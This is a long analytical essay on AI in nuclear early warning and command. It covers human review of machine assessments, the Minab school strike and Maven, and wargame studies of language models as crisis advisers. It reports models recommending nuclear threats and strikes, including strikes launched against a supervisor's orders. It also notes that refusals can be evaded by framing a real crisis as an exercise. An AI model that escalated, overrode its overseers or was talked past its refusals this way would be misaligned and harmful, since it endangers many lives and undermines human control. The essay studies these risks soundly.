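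A human check can make a system less accurate overall and still be worth having. Suppose a program produces 1,000 assessments, of which 50 are wrong. An officer who accepts them all makes 50 mistakes. An officer who catches 60% of the wrong ones but also rejects 10% of the right ones makes 115 mistakes, 20 by accepting wrong assessments and 95 by rejecting right ones. The second officer wrongly accepts 30 fewer assessments but wrongly rejects 95, so does better only if a wrong acceptance is more than about three times as bad as a wrong rejection. Most people would probably say it is when the assessment reports a nuclear attack under way, at least if the country's submarines are safe. An officer checking a filter that sorts thousands of hot spots may do more harm than good.

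### What a check requires

To catch a wrong assessment, a person needs access to the underlying data, an independent source to check the data against, the skill to judge both, enough time, and the authority to disagree. The table applies these conditions to the three minutes that Blair's timetable allows for assessing a warning, and to a slower crisis.

| Condition | Three minutes | Several days |
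|---|---|---|
| Access to the data | Only what is already on a screen | Staff can ask for raw data and old records |
| Independent source | Radars may not see the missiles yet | New images, other agencies, allies |
| Skill | Whatever the crew has practised | Specialists can join |
| Time | A few short questions | Hours for each question |
| Authority to disagree | Only if the procedure already gives it | Staff can take a dispute to their superiors |

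Engineers can do more about access than about the other conditions. An officer can check NORAD's missile count at a glance against a direct sensor display, but cannot check a program like Pathfinder that way. Spending five seconds on each of its 300 or more sensors would take at least 25 minutes.

Radar may not be able to provide an independent check at first, because the missiles would still be below its horizon. In Blair's timetable, the radars may detect nothing until minute 15. An officer who telephones a radar site at minute 3 and hears that its screens are empty therefore learns almost nothing about whether the attack is real. Empty screens at minute 20 would be strong evidence of a false alarm.

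Using the authority to act on doubts about a computer's warning takes no time during an alarm, but someone has to grant that authority beforehand. Petrov could report in 1983 that his computer was wrong, but Strategic Air Command's duty officer in June 1980 had to alert the bomber crews even if the warning on the screen looked suspect.

The president is less able than the crew to check the machine's assessment. Blair allows one minute for the briefing, and a president has neither the sensor displays nor the training to read them. The president can ask whether two kinds of sensor have reported the attack and whether any one program handled both reports, but the people on the call would have to know the answers.

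People might not be able to check a machine's assessment in time. Shanahan warns that decision-makers may be unaware that AI has shaped their picture of events, because much of the AI will be in ordinary intelligence systems outside nuclear command. He also expects automation bias to be worse when people are short of time, under stress and faced with ambiguous evidence, and thinks there may be no time in a real crisis to ask how AI influenced a recommendation. He ran military AI projects, but he offers no measurements to support these judgments. For language models, he wants staff to disclose explicitly whenever they use generative AI in an assessment that supports nuclear planning, which would take a line of text.

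### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Pentagon investigated the strike but had not published its report by October. Officials planned to withhold it until after the midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Most of what the public knows about the findings comes from unnamed officials.

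The fullest account is a Bloomberg investigation that appeared in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The school stood on land that was once part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps compound. Builders had apparently finished walls and entrances separating it from the base by 2017, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed and recorded the changes, but in a system that wasn't connected to the main database that informs targeting. That database still listed the site as a military facility.

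Staff then fed that listing into the Maven Smart System, software made by Palantir that combines more than 150 kinds of input and helps commanders plan strikes. Its recommended targets for the first day included the site. Preparing a list of proposed targets had taken hours in earlier conflicts, and Maven cut much of that work to several minutes.

According to officials involved in the investigation, some staff at Central Command, which carried out the strike, relied too much on the AI in Maven. They expected it to flag out-of-date or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Both statements can be true, and nobody was checking the data if the staff thought the software was doing it and the company thought the staff were.

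An earlier article, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), cites former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign. They said the compound had probably been on a target list that people had compiled over decades. Human reviewers would have looked at it again in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike, and could have asked for software to compare old and new satellite images if they had noticed anything odd. Nobody has established whether they did. Albergotti thinks AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since a closer look at the images or an internet search might have revealed the school.

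The two accounts agree that the record was wrong before Maven used it, but disagree about whether trust in the software made people less likely to notice. Bloomberg's sources took part in the investigation, so they were better placed to know, but they were anonymous and said they could share only some of what they knew. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that investigators had examined whether AI models were to blame, and that Claude works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* notes that no available reporting establishes that an AI system decided by itself to attack the school.

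Other findings concern people and institutions. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report that senior officials ignored repeated warnings to recheck old target intelligence. An official quoted by Egypt Independent said the failures went back years and had several layers. A UN fact-finding mission concluded in September that failing to update the intelligence and confirm the target was more than negligence, and that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that the mission also said the United States had relied on intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site. Bloomberg's account does not mention a commander, so the reason for choosing the target remains uncertain.

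### Was time the problem?

Minab differs from a missile warning in an important way, because the United States chose when to attack and several conditions for a good check were present. Satellite images and independent public information about the school existed, and at least one analyst had the skill to notice the school, but the warning never reached the people who approved the target.

Speed still mattered, because the government wanted an overwhelming first day and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. If N targets each need t minutes of review and each reviewer has T minutes, checking the list takes N × t ÷ T reviewers.

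Central Command had cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one. If the team had been asked to look at 1,000 targets over two eight-hour days, ten people dividing the work could have spent almost ten minutes on each target, while one person would have had 58 seconds. In fact, nobody on the team looked at the school, because of the cuts and because commanders chose not to involve the team in planning. Officials could not say whether a review by the team would have raised doubts.

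Software that speeds up only the production of targets worsens the shortage of people to review them. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) reports former officials' view that the systems largely did what they were programmed to do, but the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told him that the military was using these systems mainly to generate as many potential targets as possible.

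A missile-warning filter, such as the Space Force's false-track software, leaves staff with fewer tracks to look at and more time for each. Before asking whether people can check an AI system, it helps to know whether the system gives them more to check or less.

Outdated records could also mislead a warning crew, even if the sensor data were only seconds old. A program that judges whether a track is hostile may use a list of known missile bases, a file on what each base usually fires and a register of announced space launches. If any of these were out of date, the assessment could be wrong even though the radar track was accurate, as with the Norwegian rocket in 1995. Agahi also connects Minab to nuclear warning, treating the strike as an example of what can happen when people rely on AI-generated assessments without adequately verifying the intelligence behind them.

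### Would explanations help?

The most common proposal is for the software to explain its assessment. A good explanation shows the officer where to look. If a screen indicates that a reported attack is based on data from one satellite and no radar, the officer knows at once that radar confirmation is missing.

But at 250 words a minute, reading a 300-word explanation would take 72 seconds, or 40% of the three minutes for assessment. An explanation can also describe the program's reasoning accurately and still be useless if the data is wrong. At Minab, a program could have accurately explained that it recommended the site because the database listed it as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and that explanation might have made the recommendation more convincing.

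The date someone last verified the listing would have been more useful. For nuclear warning, the equivalent is a short record of which sensors contributed to an assessment, when each reported, and which other records the program used. An officer can compare this record with a separate display, which is much harder to do with a paragraph of reasons, particularly if a language model wrote it.

### Displayed uncertainty

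Staff who lack time to check every assessment could use confidence scores to pick out the doubtful ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 assessments are wrong and staff have time to check 100. If they choose at random, they will find about 5 of the errors. If they choose the 100 with the lowest scores, and those include 60% of the errors, they can find up to 30.

The other 20 errors would have higher scores, so staff would be less likely to look at them. These are the errors described earlier, in which a classifier gives an unfamiliar input an extremely high score. Displaying uncertainty makes them harder to catch if people treat a high score as a reason not to check. The Minab error might well have been one of them. A program can report how well a target fits the plan, or how sharp the image is, without estimating the chance that a database entry is seven years out of date.

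Sorting assessments by score also helps only when there are many of them. In a reported nuclear attack, only one assessment matters, and staff should check it whatever its score. But an officer who sees a score of 60% will presumably look harder for evidence that the attack isn't real than one who sees 99%, so a falsely high score could lead staff to stop looking too soon.

### Practising on deliberate faults

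Serious errors in a good system would be rare, so crews might work for years without seeing one. Trainers can put wrong outputs into exercises and see who notices. This gives crews practice at catching the machine's mistakes, and it would show commanders how often crews catch them, which commanders can't learn from error-free service.

The measurement would be rough at first. If a crew missed 6 of 30 planted errors, its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 37%. Pooling results from many crews would narrow the range, but only for the kinds of error the trainers had thought of. They might think of a broken sensor, for example, but not of a school on an old military site.

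Too many faults in exercises could also make crews distrust the machine more than they should, for example if it is wrong in one exercise out of five but only one real case out of a thousand. Trainers can tell crews the real error rate, but that may not persuade people who have just watched the program fail repeatedly.

A separate test facility is the right place to plant faults, even if crews behave a little differently when they know they are in an exercise. Planting faults in the operational system would be more realistic, but it would recreate the conditions for the false alarm of November 1979.

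### A second team without the machine

Having a second group of people make their own assessment without seeing the program's is the remedy that comes closest to real independence, because they cannot copy its answer. If both groups work at the same time, the second adds no delay unless the groups disagree.

Suppose officers using the software accept 40% of its false attack reports, and a second team working from the sensor displays would wrongly see an attack in 20% of the same cases. If the errors were independent, both teams would be wrong in 8% of cases. If the second team relied on the same faulty source, it could be wrong every time the officers were, and the figure would stay at 40%.

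Minab shows how that could happen. A second team that took its information from the main target database would also have identified the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. It would have needed recent images, or the analyst's 2019 note, to reach a different answer. A second team that works without the software is still not independent if it uses the same data.

As with two sensors, requiring both teams to agree would mean missing more real attacks. If the first team missed 2% of them and the second, working without help, missed 5%, requiring agreement would mean missing about 7%. The procedure would need to specify beforehand what happens when the teams disagree. A sensible rule would be to report the disagreement as an unconfirmed warning instead of using the president's limited time to resolve it.

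The usual objection to a second team is staffing. The team is expensive and in most years produces no visible results, so cutting it looks like an obvious way to save money. The Pentagon's civilian-harm teams had some of the same purpose. Their reviews had become routine but were never mandatory, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut their total staff by about 90%. If a nuclear command wanted a second team to survive a change of leadership, it would have to make the team's assessment a required step.

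### Using software to check software

After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions had already found some anomalies. This supports Albergotti's argument that AI could prevent such errors as well as contribute to them. Software can compare every site on a list with its latest image, which a team of ten could not do in two days.

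This evidence is thin, however, because the source is anonymous and gives neither the number of anomalies nor the number of false warnings. A checker that flagged half of all targets would catch many errors but leave people with nearly as much work as before. Staff might also rely on the checker as they reportedly relied on the original software, though with better reason.

Agahi suggests a narrower use in nuclear warning, looking for unusual patterns in sensor readings that point to faulty equipment. If the program flags a particular satellite's readings as unusual, the officer has something definite to do, such as looking at another satellite or calling the engineers. A wrong flag wastes about a minute, as long as the procedure makes it a reason to check the sensor and never proof that the alarm is false.

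## How do language models behave as advisers in simulated nuclear crises?

In simulated crises, language models often recommend nuclear threats and sometimes nuclear strikes. Their recommendations also change with the wording of the question and the rules of the game, and even from one run to the next, so their advice is hard to rely on. The main nuclear experiments did not put people through the same crises, so they don't show whether language models are more warlike than people.

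Armed forces are interested in language models because much of a staff's work in a crisis is reading and writing. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) reports that companies advertise the models for tasks from evaluating intelligence to drafting courses of action, the options a staff gives a commander. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes a hypothetical staff officer at US European Command who gives a model data on Russian troop movements and asks for ways to deter Russia.

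Advice given in a crisis can't be checked against a correct answer, as a missile classifier's output can, because leaders try only one option and nobody sees how the others would have ended. Probasco and colleagues similarly distinguish predicting where a ballistic missile will land, which follows physical laws, from predicting what people will do. Researchers have therefore put language models in simulated crises and recorded the models' choices.

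### The first experiments

The best-known early study is *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Rivera and colleagues. As Elbaum and Panter describe it, one model played all eight countries over 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. Rivera and colleagues tested five models in three starting situations and ran each simulation ten times.

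Every model escalated at first, and none de-escalated over the course of a simulation. GPT-4-Base escalated most. It was the only model not trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it to give the kinds they prefer. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, add that peaceful actions were more common than escalation. Violent and nuclear actions were rare, but most of the models took some.

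Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared language models with national security experts in a wargame between the United States and China. According to Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, the models could be more aggressive than the experts, and the models' answers changed with the scenario. The game had no nuclear options, so it cannot show whether models are more likely than people to use nuclear weapons.

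The models in both studies are several generations old. Fujimoto and Benz report that in 2025 Xu and colleagues found similar problems in 12 newer models, including nuclear strikes launched against a supervisor's orders, and that models with better reasoning were not safer.

### Payne's crisis games

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models played 21 games totalling 329 turns.

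On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time. The models saw 30 possible actions described in words. Payne gave each action a hidden score, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. A full conventional assault scored 80 and a limited nuclear strike 450. The side with the higher-scoring action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

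Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of the games. That figure may be too high, because he counts every action that scored 450 or more, and his scale puts two threats, at 850 and 950, above a strike. A model that threatened to destroy cities but fired nothing could therefore count as having used a nuclear weapon. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times, but only Gemini chose it. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the game, to represent accidents, sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one.

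No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model chose was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which models did about 7% of the time. At least one accident occurred in 18 of the 21 games. The instructions prompted models to consider telling their opponents that an escalation had been unintended, but none did, and the opponents treated the accidents as deliberate.

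### What deadlines changed

Nine games had only a general limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, which Payne told the models about and enforced. The win counts below exclude games a model played against itself.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Average action score without | Average action score with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 78 | 200 |
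| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 187 | 198 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 183 | 180 |

Only GPT-5.2 became much more aggressive when it faced a deadline. Without one, it signaled restraint and followed through, so its opponents learned that they could safely escalate. Under a deadline, it sometimes stayed restrained until the last turns and then escalated sharply. In a contest over mineral rights, it was behind on the final turn, reasoned that it would have no later chance to recover, and won with a limited nuclear strike.

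GPT-5.2 played only 12 games, winning none of the four without a deadline and six of the eight with one. If deadlines made no difference, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 6% of the time. Its opponents could also explain some of the difference, because it played Gemini, the weakest player overall, in five of the eight deadline games but only one of the other four. Against Claude, however, GPT-5.2 lost all three games without a deadline and won all three with one.

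The average scores are more direct evidence, but a few extreme choices change them a lot. In an 11-turn game, one action that scores 950 adds about 86 points to the average.

A bigger problem is that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios. The open-ended games were about alliances and rising powers. The deadline games included one in which the opponent seemed about to strike first and, according to the instructions, success required decisive nuclear action. Payne accepts that he cannot fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the scenarios, but argues that each model behaved consistently enough across scenarios to make the deadlines the likelier cause.

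This is a reasonable reply, because GPT-5.2 escalated even in the contest over minerals, where the country's survival was not at stake. The other two models' averages barely moved, so the stories did not push every model upwards. But GPT-5.2 may simply be more sensitive to the stories. Playing the same story with and without a deadline would test this. Payne says that GPT-5.2 held back in early rounds of the first-strike story when nobody enforced the deadline, but his list of open-ended games does not include that story. Nobody seems to have published a replication yet.

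The final turn also removes a major reason for restraint. No one can retaliate after the game ends, so a losing player has little to lose by escalating. In a real war, the other side could still retaliate after the deadline. But the lack of retaliation can't be the whole explanation, because two copies of GPT-5.2 that played each other without a special deadline reached turn 40 and neither went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, although one was slightly behind. The way the instructions described the consequences of losing probably mattered too.

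Payne's deadlines were also set in turns, but a president facing a missile attack has minutes to decide. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026) tested both kinds of deadline by having pairs of models negotiate a job contract. With a limit of five to nine turns, pairs of GPT-5.1 models reached a deal at least 98% of the time. With a limit of four to six minutes, they reached a deal only 4% of the time if told the limit once at the start, and 32% of the time if told the remaining time on every turn.

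The models had no clock in these hiring negotiations. Hiring is very different from nuclear war, but a model advising during an attack would have the same difficulty unless its software kept telling it how many minutes remained. If Payne is right about GPT-5.2, those reminders could also make the advice more aggressive.

### One model, three different results

GPT-5.2 was also tested in two later experiments, with very different results. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found that it launched a nuclear strike in 93% to 100% of runs, depending on the scenario and language. Jensen and colleagues found that each model they tested, including GPT-5.2, chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers about escalation.

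Differences in the rules probably explain much of the gap. Touchent's models advised a country in the last round of a board game. Only that country had nuclear weapons, launching one would win the game immediately, and the instructions contained nothing about civilians. Jensen and colleagues described 76 crises and offered five choices: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. Models had no score to win, but they still chose to threaten nuclear force in 8% to 22% of their answers, depending on the model.

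Touchent was mainly interested in the effect of language. In a scenario where neither side was ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of runs in English but only 17% in Japanese. Where its country was already winning, it launched in 40% of English runs and never in Japanese. Touchent then added an instruction to the English prompt about which language to reason in. In the winning scenario, the launch rate rose to 93% when the model was told to reason in English and was 37% when it was told to reason in Japanese. Touchent concludes that reasoning in Japanese inhibits launching, but the instruction to reason in Japanese barely changed the original 40% rate, while the instruction to reason in English more than doubled it.

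Jensen and colleagues measured how much language models' answers varied when nothing important had changed. They put every question to eight models five times, with the options in random order, and collected about 380,000 answers. The study was a joint project of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, and Scale AI, which also sells a chatbot to the military. Scale AI therefore has an interest in the subject, although the results would be unlikely to help it sell chatbots.

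All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24% of the questions, and 42% for DeepSeek-V3.2, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five, an officer who asks once and gets that answer cannot know that the model would usually have recommended something milder.

Some of this variation comes from the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Jensen and colleagues set it to 1. A lower setting would presumably make the answers more consistent, but it would not make them more cautious or correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, gave the most consistent answers about escalation but also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

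Models also chose a nuclear option more often when advising North Korea (31% of the time) than when advising the United States (10%). This may reflect bias or real differences in the countries' nuclear policies. Jensen and colleagues could not tell which, because they had no correct answers to compare the models' choices with.

They also added sentences saying that the crisis threatened the state's survival and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response. This raised GPT-5.2's rate of nuclear options by 4.2 percentage points, but five of the eight models showed no significant change. The sentences set no deadline, so this result does not contradict Payne, but it suggests that adding pressure to the wording does not always greatly change GPT-5.2's advice.

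### Would models behave this way in a real crisis?

Touchent chose a board game partly because several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer direct questions about using nuclear weapons. A model that refuses when asked directly but launches in a game might not launch if it were told the crisis was real. But an officer could get around a refusal by describing a real crisis as an exercise.

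Payne replies to a related criticism, that his Cold War setting led the models to imitate history. He points out that each model kept its own style whichever side it played, and that the three behaved very differently given the same background. This is good evidence that the setting did not dictate their choices. It does not rule out that they treated the crisis as fiction, because they could have done so and still played it differently.

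He also argues that the models' stated reasons were more than excuses written afterwards, because each model had to assess the situation before choosing an action. This order gives his argument some support, since the assessment was part of the model's input when it chose, but it does not show that a different assessment would have led to a different action. Researchers could test this by editing the assessment and seeing whether the action changes.

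The lack of a human comparison is harder to fix. Payne contrasts the models' behaviour with that of real leaders, who have not used nuclear weapons since 1945, but those leaders faced real deaths and were not trying to win territory on a points scale. A fairer comparison would be with people playing the same game, although they too would know that nobody would die. Pauly studied games played by people, but their rules were different. Jensen and colleagues want experts to answer their questions too, and say that this would take a wide range of people because experts disagree sharply.

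### Can better instructions solve the problem?

Elbaum and Panter think the early warnings about escalation were overdone. They used Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, to repeat part of Rivera and colleagues' experiment, and ran each version ten times. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.01 cut the average escalation score by 48%. Telling the model to write down ways to reduce the risk before acting cut it by 57%. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

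Their results show that a model's escalation in one experiment is not a fixed trait. The nuclear actions also disappeared, but the ten original runs had included only about six. After ten runs without any, the chance that a run will include one could still be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence.

A lower escalation score also does not necessarily mean better advice. Elbaum and Panter acknowledge that the game does not measure whether the countries achieved their aims. A model that always recommended doing nothing would score well, even if doing nothing encouraged an attack. If fewer than 50 extra words can halve the escalation, a careless or hostile change to the instructions might increase it just as easily.

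### Advice and sensor processing

Staff who use a language model for advice should therefore put the same question to it many times, changing the wording, the order of the options and the description of the deadline. They should show decision-makers the most common answer and how much the answers varied. This would expose unstable advice, but stable advice could still be wrong. Testing only in calm scenarios is not enough, because GPT-5.2 would have looked reliably restrained if judged on Payne's open-ended games alone. Jensen and colleagues add that each finished system needs its own tests, because its instructions, documents and tools may change how the underlying model behaves.

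These experiments provide very little evidence about software that sorts satellite or radar tracks, because such software does not choose between threats and concessions. In the conversation published by ChinaTalk, the former White House official Chris McGuire objects to the slogan "no AI in NC3" because it does not distinguish early warning, where he expects large benefits, from the decision to use nuclear weapons. The wargames support his caution about the decision, but they cannot confirm the benefits he expects in early warning.

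The two uses overlap if a language model turns sensor reports into a written judgment about whether an attack is under way. Even if the classifier is reliable, the judgment could change with the wording of the prompt. Staff would need to test the model's summaries separately, for example by giving it the same sensor reports with different descriptions of the political crisis and checking whether the number of missiles in its summaries changes.

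## Which tasks can AI safely take on, and which have states ruled out?

AI can safely predict equipment failures, flag faulty sensors and sort missile tracks, as long as staff can still see everything it has sorted. It should not judge whether a nuclear attack is under way or order a launch. Governments have ruled out less than this, because most of their promises cover only the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Software could do much of the work leading up to that decision without breaking those promises.

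Four questions help to sort the tasks. Can a person check the output before anyone acts on it? Are there real data to test the software on? If the software is wrong, is there still a check that doesn't depend on it? Can someone undo an error before it does serious harm? The answers below are judgments, and people who know the classified systems might answer some of the questions differently.

| Task | Time to check? | Real test data? | Independent check remains? | Error can be undone? | Use AI? |
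|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | Yes, usually days | Yes, repair records | Yes, technicians inspect the part | Usually | Yes |
| Network defence | Yes for a flag, no for automatic blocking | Yes, but attackers change methods | Yes, if staff can inspect the line | Not if it cuts a vital line during an attack | Yes for flags, rarely for blocking |
| Sensor-fault detection | Usually, with a call or a second display | Yes for common faults | Yes, other sensors | Yes, if a flag only prompts a check | Yes |
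| Track sorting | Yes, if the software ranks tracks | Yes, except for unfamiliar missiles | Yes, if staff see the raw tracks | Yes, unless it deletes them | Yes, for ranking |
| Data fusion | Only against separate displays | For single launches, not mass attacks | Only if engineers build one in | Until someone acts on it | Only beside separate displays |
| Attack assessment | About three minutes | No | Only if people also assess separately | Not after a launch | No |
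| Response options | Hours in a regional war, almost none in a missile attack | Exercises and wargames only | Yes, if planners also work without it | Until the president gives the order | For drafting in a slow crisis |
| Launch authority | No | No | No | No | No |

### The close calls

Maintenance looks like the easiest task to give AI safely, and Shanahan similarly expects AI to add clear value with minimal risk in behind-the-scenes work such as weapon safety and security. But hundreds of missiles may contain the same valve, so if software wrongly rates that valve as sound and technicians stop inspecting it, one mistake could disable much of the force. Using AI's forecasts of part failures to add inspections is safer than using them to cancel scheduled ones.

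Network defence is a harder case because an intruder's program can spread in seconds, and waiting for a person to approve a response may be too slow. It is reasonable to let software disconnect an infected office computer, since staff can reconnect it later. Disconnecting a line that carries attack warnings or launch orders is more dangerous. In a war, that line would carry messages it had never carried in peacetime, and software trained to recognise normal traffic might block them. An adversary could also send suspicious traffic to make the software cut the line. On such lines the software should only alert staff, unless a second line is already working.

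Data fusion is the hardest task to judge, because it can expose sensor errors but can also make the two reports less independent. Adding separate displays keeps most of the benefit and lets officers compare independent reports again. But it also gives officers more to look at, and the fused picture may show an attack that a direct display doesn't. The procedure should already tell staff to report such an attack as unconfirmed.

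Whether software should help prepare response options depends largely on whether planners can check its output. They can check whether an aircraft can reach a target or whether two missiles would arrive too close together, but not a forecast of how an enemy leader would react, so software should not rank the options by their expected result. Inspecting the output also won't reveal a better option that the software left out. A president shown three sensible plans would have no reason to suspect that a better fourth exists, so at least one option should come from planners who haven't seen the software's list.

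### Design rules

Several tasks in the table get a conditional yes, and the conditions can be turned into rules for engineers.

The first is to keep a separate channel from each type of sensor to the officers, sharing no software with the AI. Engineers can check this in a test facility by feeding the fusion program nonsense data and confirming that the direct displays don't change.

The software should also be able to give no answer when its input is unlike its training data. This would add little work to track sorting. If the software left unclassified 2% of the 6,500 tracks that Space Force staff were seeing each month, they would have about four extra tracks a day to examine. In a mass attack it might classify nothing, which would be the right result for input unlike anything in its training data. But nobody should treat a missing answer as evidence. Blair wrote that NORAD could count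 an unexplained sensor failure in a crisis as a sign of attack, and a procedure that treated missing answers the same way would raise an alarm just because the input was unfamiliar.

A third rule is to keep a way of working without AI and enough people to use it. Suppose software removes 80% of the tracks and the command cuts its staff to match. If the software then fails, each remaining person has five times as many tracks to examine, perhaps in the middle of a crisis. Crews also lose skills they don't use. Running one shift in ten without the software would keep them in practice, though they would work more slowly on those shifts.

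The software should record where each piece of data came from, when it arrived and when someone last verified it. This record helps both during an alarm and afterwards. In 1979, it would probably have shown where NORAD's test data entered the live display.

AI agents are programs that can act across several computer systems with little supervision. Shanahan expects that enforcing a list of things an agent must not do will be much harder than directing it towards specific tasks. This is a reason to give software in nuclear command one narrow job and no connection through which it could do anything else. He also warns that several models working together may behave in ways nobody programmed, so testing each one alone isn't enough.

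### AI that only questions alarms

In War on the Rocks, Sankaran proposes using AI only to make the case that an alarm is false, which avoids some of these problems. Engineers would train the algorithm on past false alerts and failures of the warning system.

Such a system is attractive because its errors would mostly favour restraint. If officers trusted it too much, they would wait too long, which for a country with submarines safely at sea is much less dangerous than launching by mistake. It would also give the president information to weigh against the sensor data. Sankaran quotes Garwin's complaint that the warning system leaves a decision-maker "simply to endorse the claim of the sensors and the communication systems".

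The training data are a problem, however, because every past alarm was false, so a program could get a perfect score by calling every alarm false. Engineers would have to add simulated attacks, with all the weaknesses of simulation. One of Sankaran's two examples also doesn't fit his remedy. He describes how Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots of the US Air Force recommended against raising American readiness in 1983, when Soviet forces went on alert during the NATO exercise Able Archer. Perroots was responding to real military activity whose purpose was unclear, so a program trained to recognise false missile alarms would have had no alarm to examine.

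Sankaran does not estimate how often the program would give reasons to doubt a real attack. Suppose it does so for 90% of false alarms and 5% of real ones. The table shows the resulting chance that a double alarm is real in the earlier example, where two sensors share 1% of their false alarms.

| Situation | Before the AI examines it | If the AI objects | If the AI does not object |
|---|---|---|---|
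| Peacetime | 10% | 0.6% | 51% |
| Crisis | 92% | 38% | 99% |

The program's objection is very useful in peacetime. A government that dismissed every alarm the program objected to would wrongly dismiss one real attack in 20. If attacks came once every 1,000 years, that would be one every 20,000 years. It would also cut false double alarms from one every 113 years to one every 1,130. In a crisis, there is still a 38% chance that missiles are coming even when the program objects. That is reason for officials to check again, and perhaps to wait if their forces can survive an attack, but not to dismiss the alarm.

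A program that can only flag reasons for restraint still makes an attack look more likely when it flags none. In peacetime, the absence of a flag raises the chance that the alarm is real from 10% to 51%, as the last column shows. That figure is correct if the program catches 90% of false alarms. But if it catches only the kinds of fault in its training data, it will miss an unfamiliar one, and the officers will be more confident than before that the false alarm is real. An adversary could also try to make a real attack resemble a known false alarm.

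The proposal is worth adopting in a narrower form. The program should name a specific fault that somebody can check in seconds, such as a missile count that differs between two command posts or a track that no radar detects although it should be in range. It should not report a general probability that the alarm is false, and the procedure should never count "no fault found" as confirmation that the alarm is real. This narrower task is close to sensor-fault detection, which did well on all four tests. Many of the checks would be simple rules that need no machine learning.

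### Handing the launch to a machine

Perimeter, which the Soviet Union put into service in 1985, is the closest publicly known system to an automated launch system. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from former Soviet officers and designers, including Valery Yarynich, who worked on it and talked to the journalist David Hoffman for his history *The Dead Hand* (2009).

In Hoffman's account, the system worked in stages:

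1. The leadership activated it in a crisis.
2. It checked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and for a loss of contact with the leadership.
3. If it found both, the decision passed to a small team of duty officers in a deep bunker.
4. The officers could fire command rockets, which would fly over the country and radio launch orders to the missiles below.

Soviet designers had considered a version without the officers, but the leadership did not adopt it. Russia's missile commander said in 2011 that Perimeter was still on duty. Outsiders can't confirm whether the current version still depends on people in the same way.

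Perimeter does better on the four tests than its nickname suggests. Its conditions included actual explosions, so the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 would not have met them. There are also plenty of real data on what a nuclear explosion looks like, because governments have carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests (Associated Press, *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, carried by WSOC-TV). Perimeter's weak point is the officers' role. They could refuse to launch, but they would be cut off in a bunker with little information beyond the system's own output, so they would have few facts on which to base a refusal.

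In a 2019 War on the Rocks article, *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed that the United States consider an AI system with "predetermined response decisions" that would detect an attack, decide and direct the nuclear forces. They argued that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles were shortening the time between detection and impact so much that the existing command system might be unable to respond.

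This proposal has more merit than its critics usually allow. A president would make the choices in advance, with time to think and take advice, instead of in a few minutes on the telephone. An adversary would gain nothing by killing the president, which would reduce the fear that pushes leaders to decide early. The proposal also addresses a real problem, since a missile from a nearby submarine could land before Blair's timetable ends.

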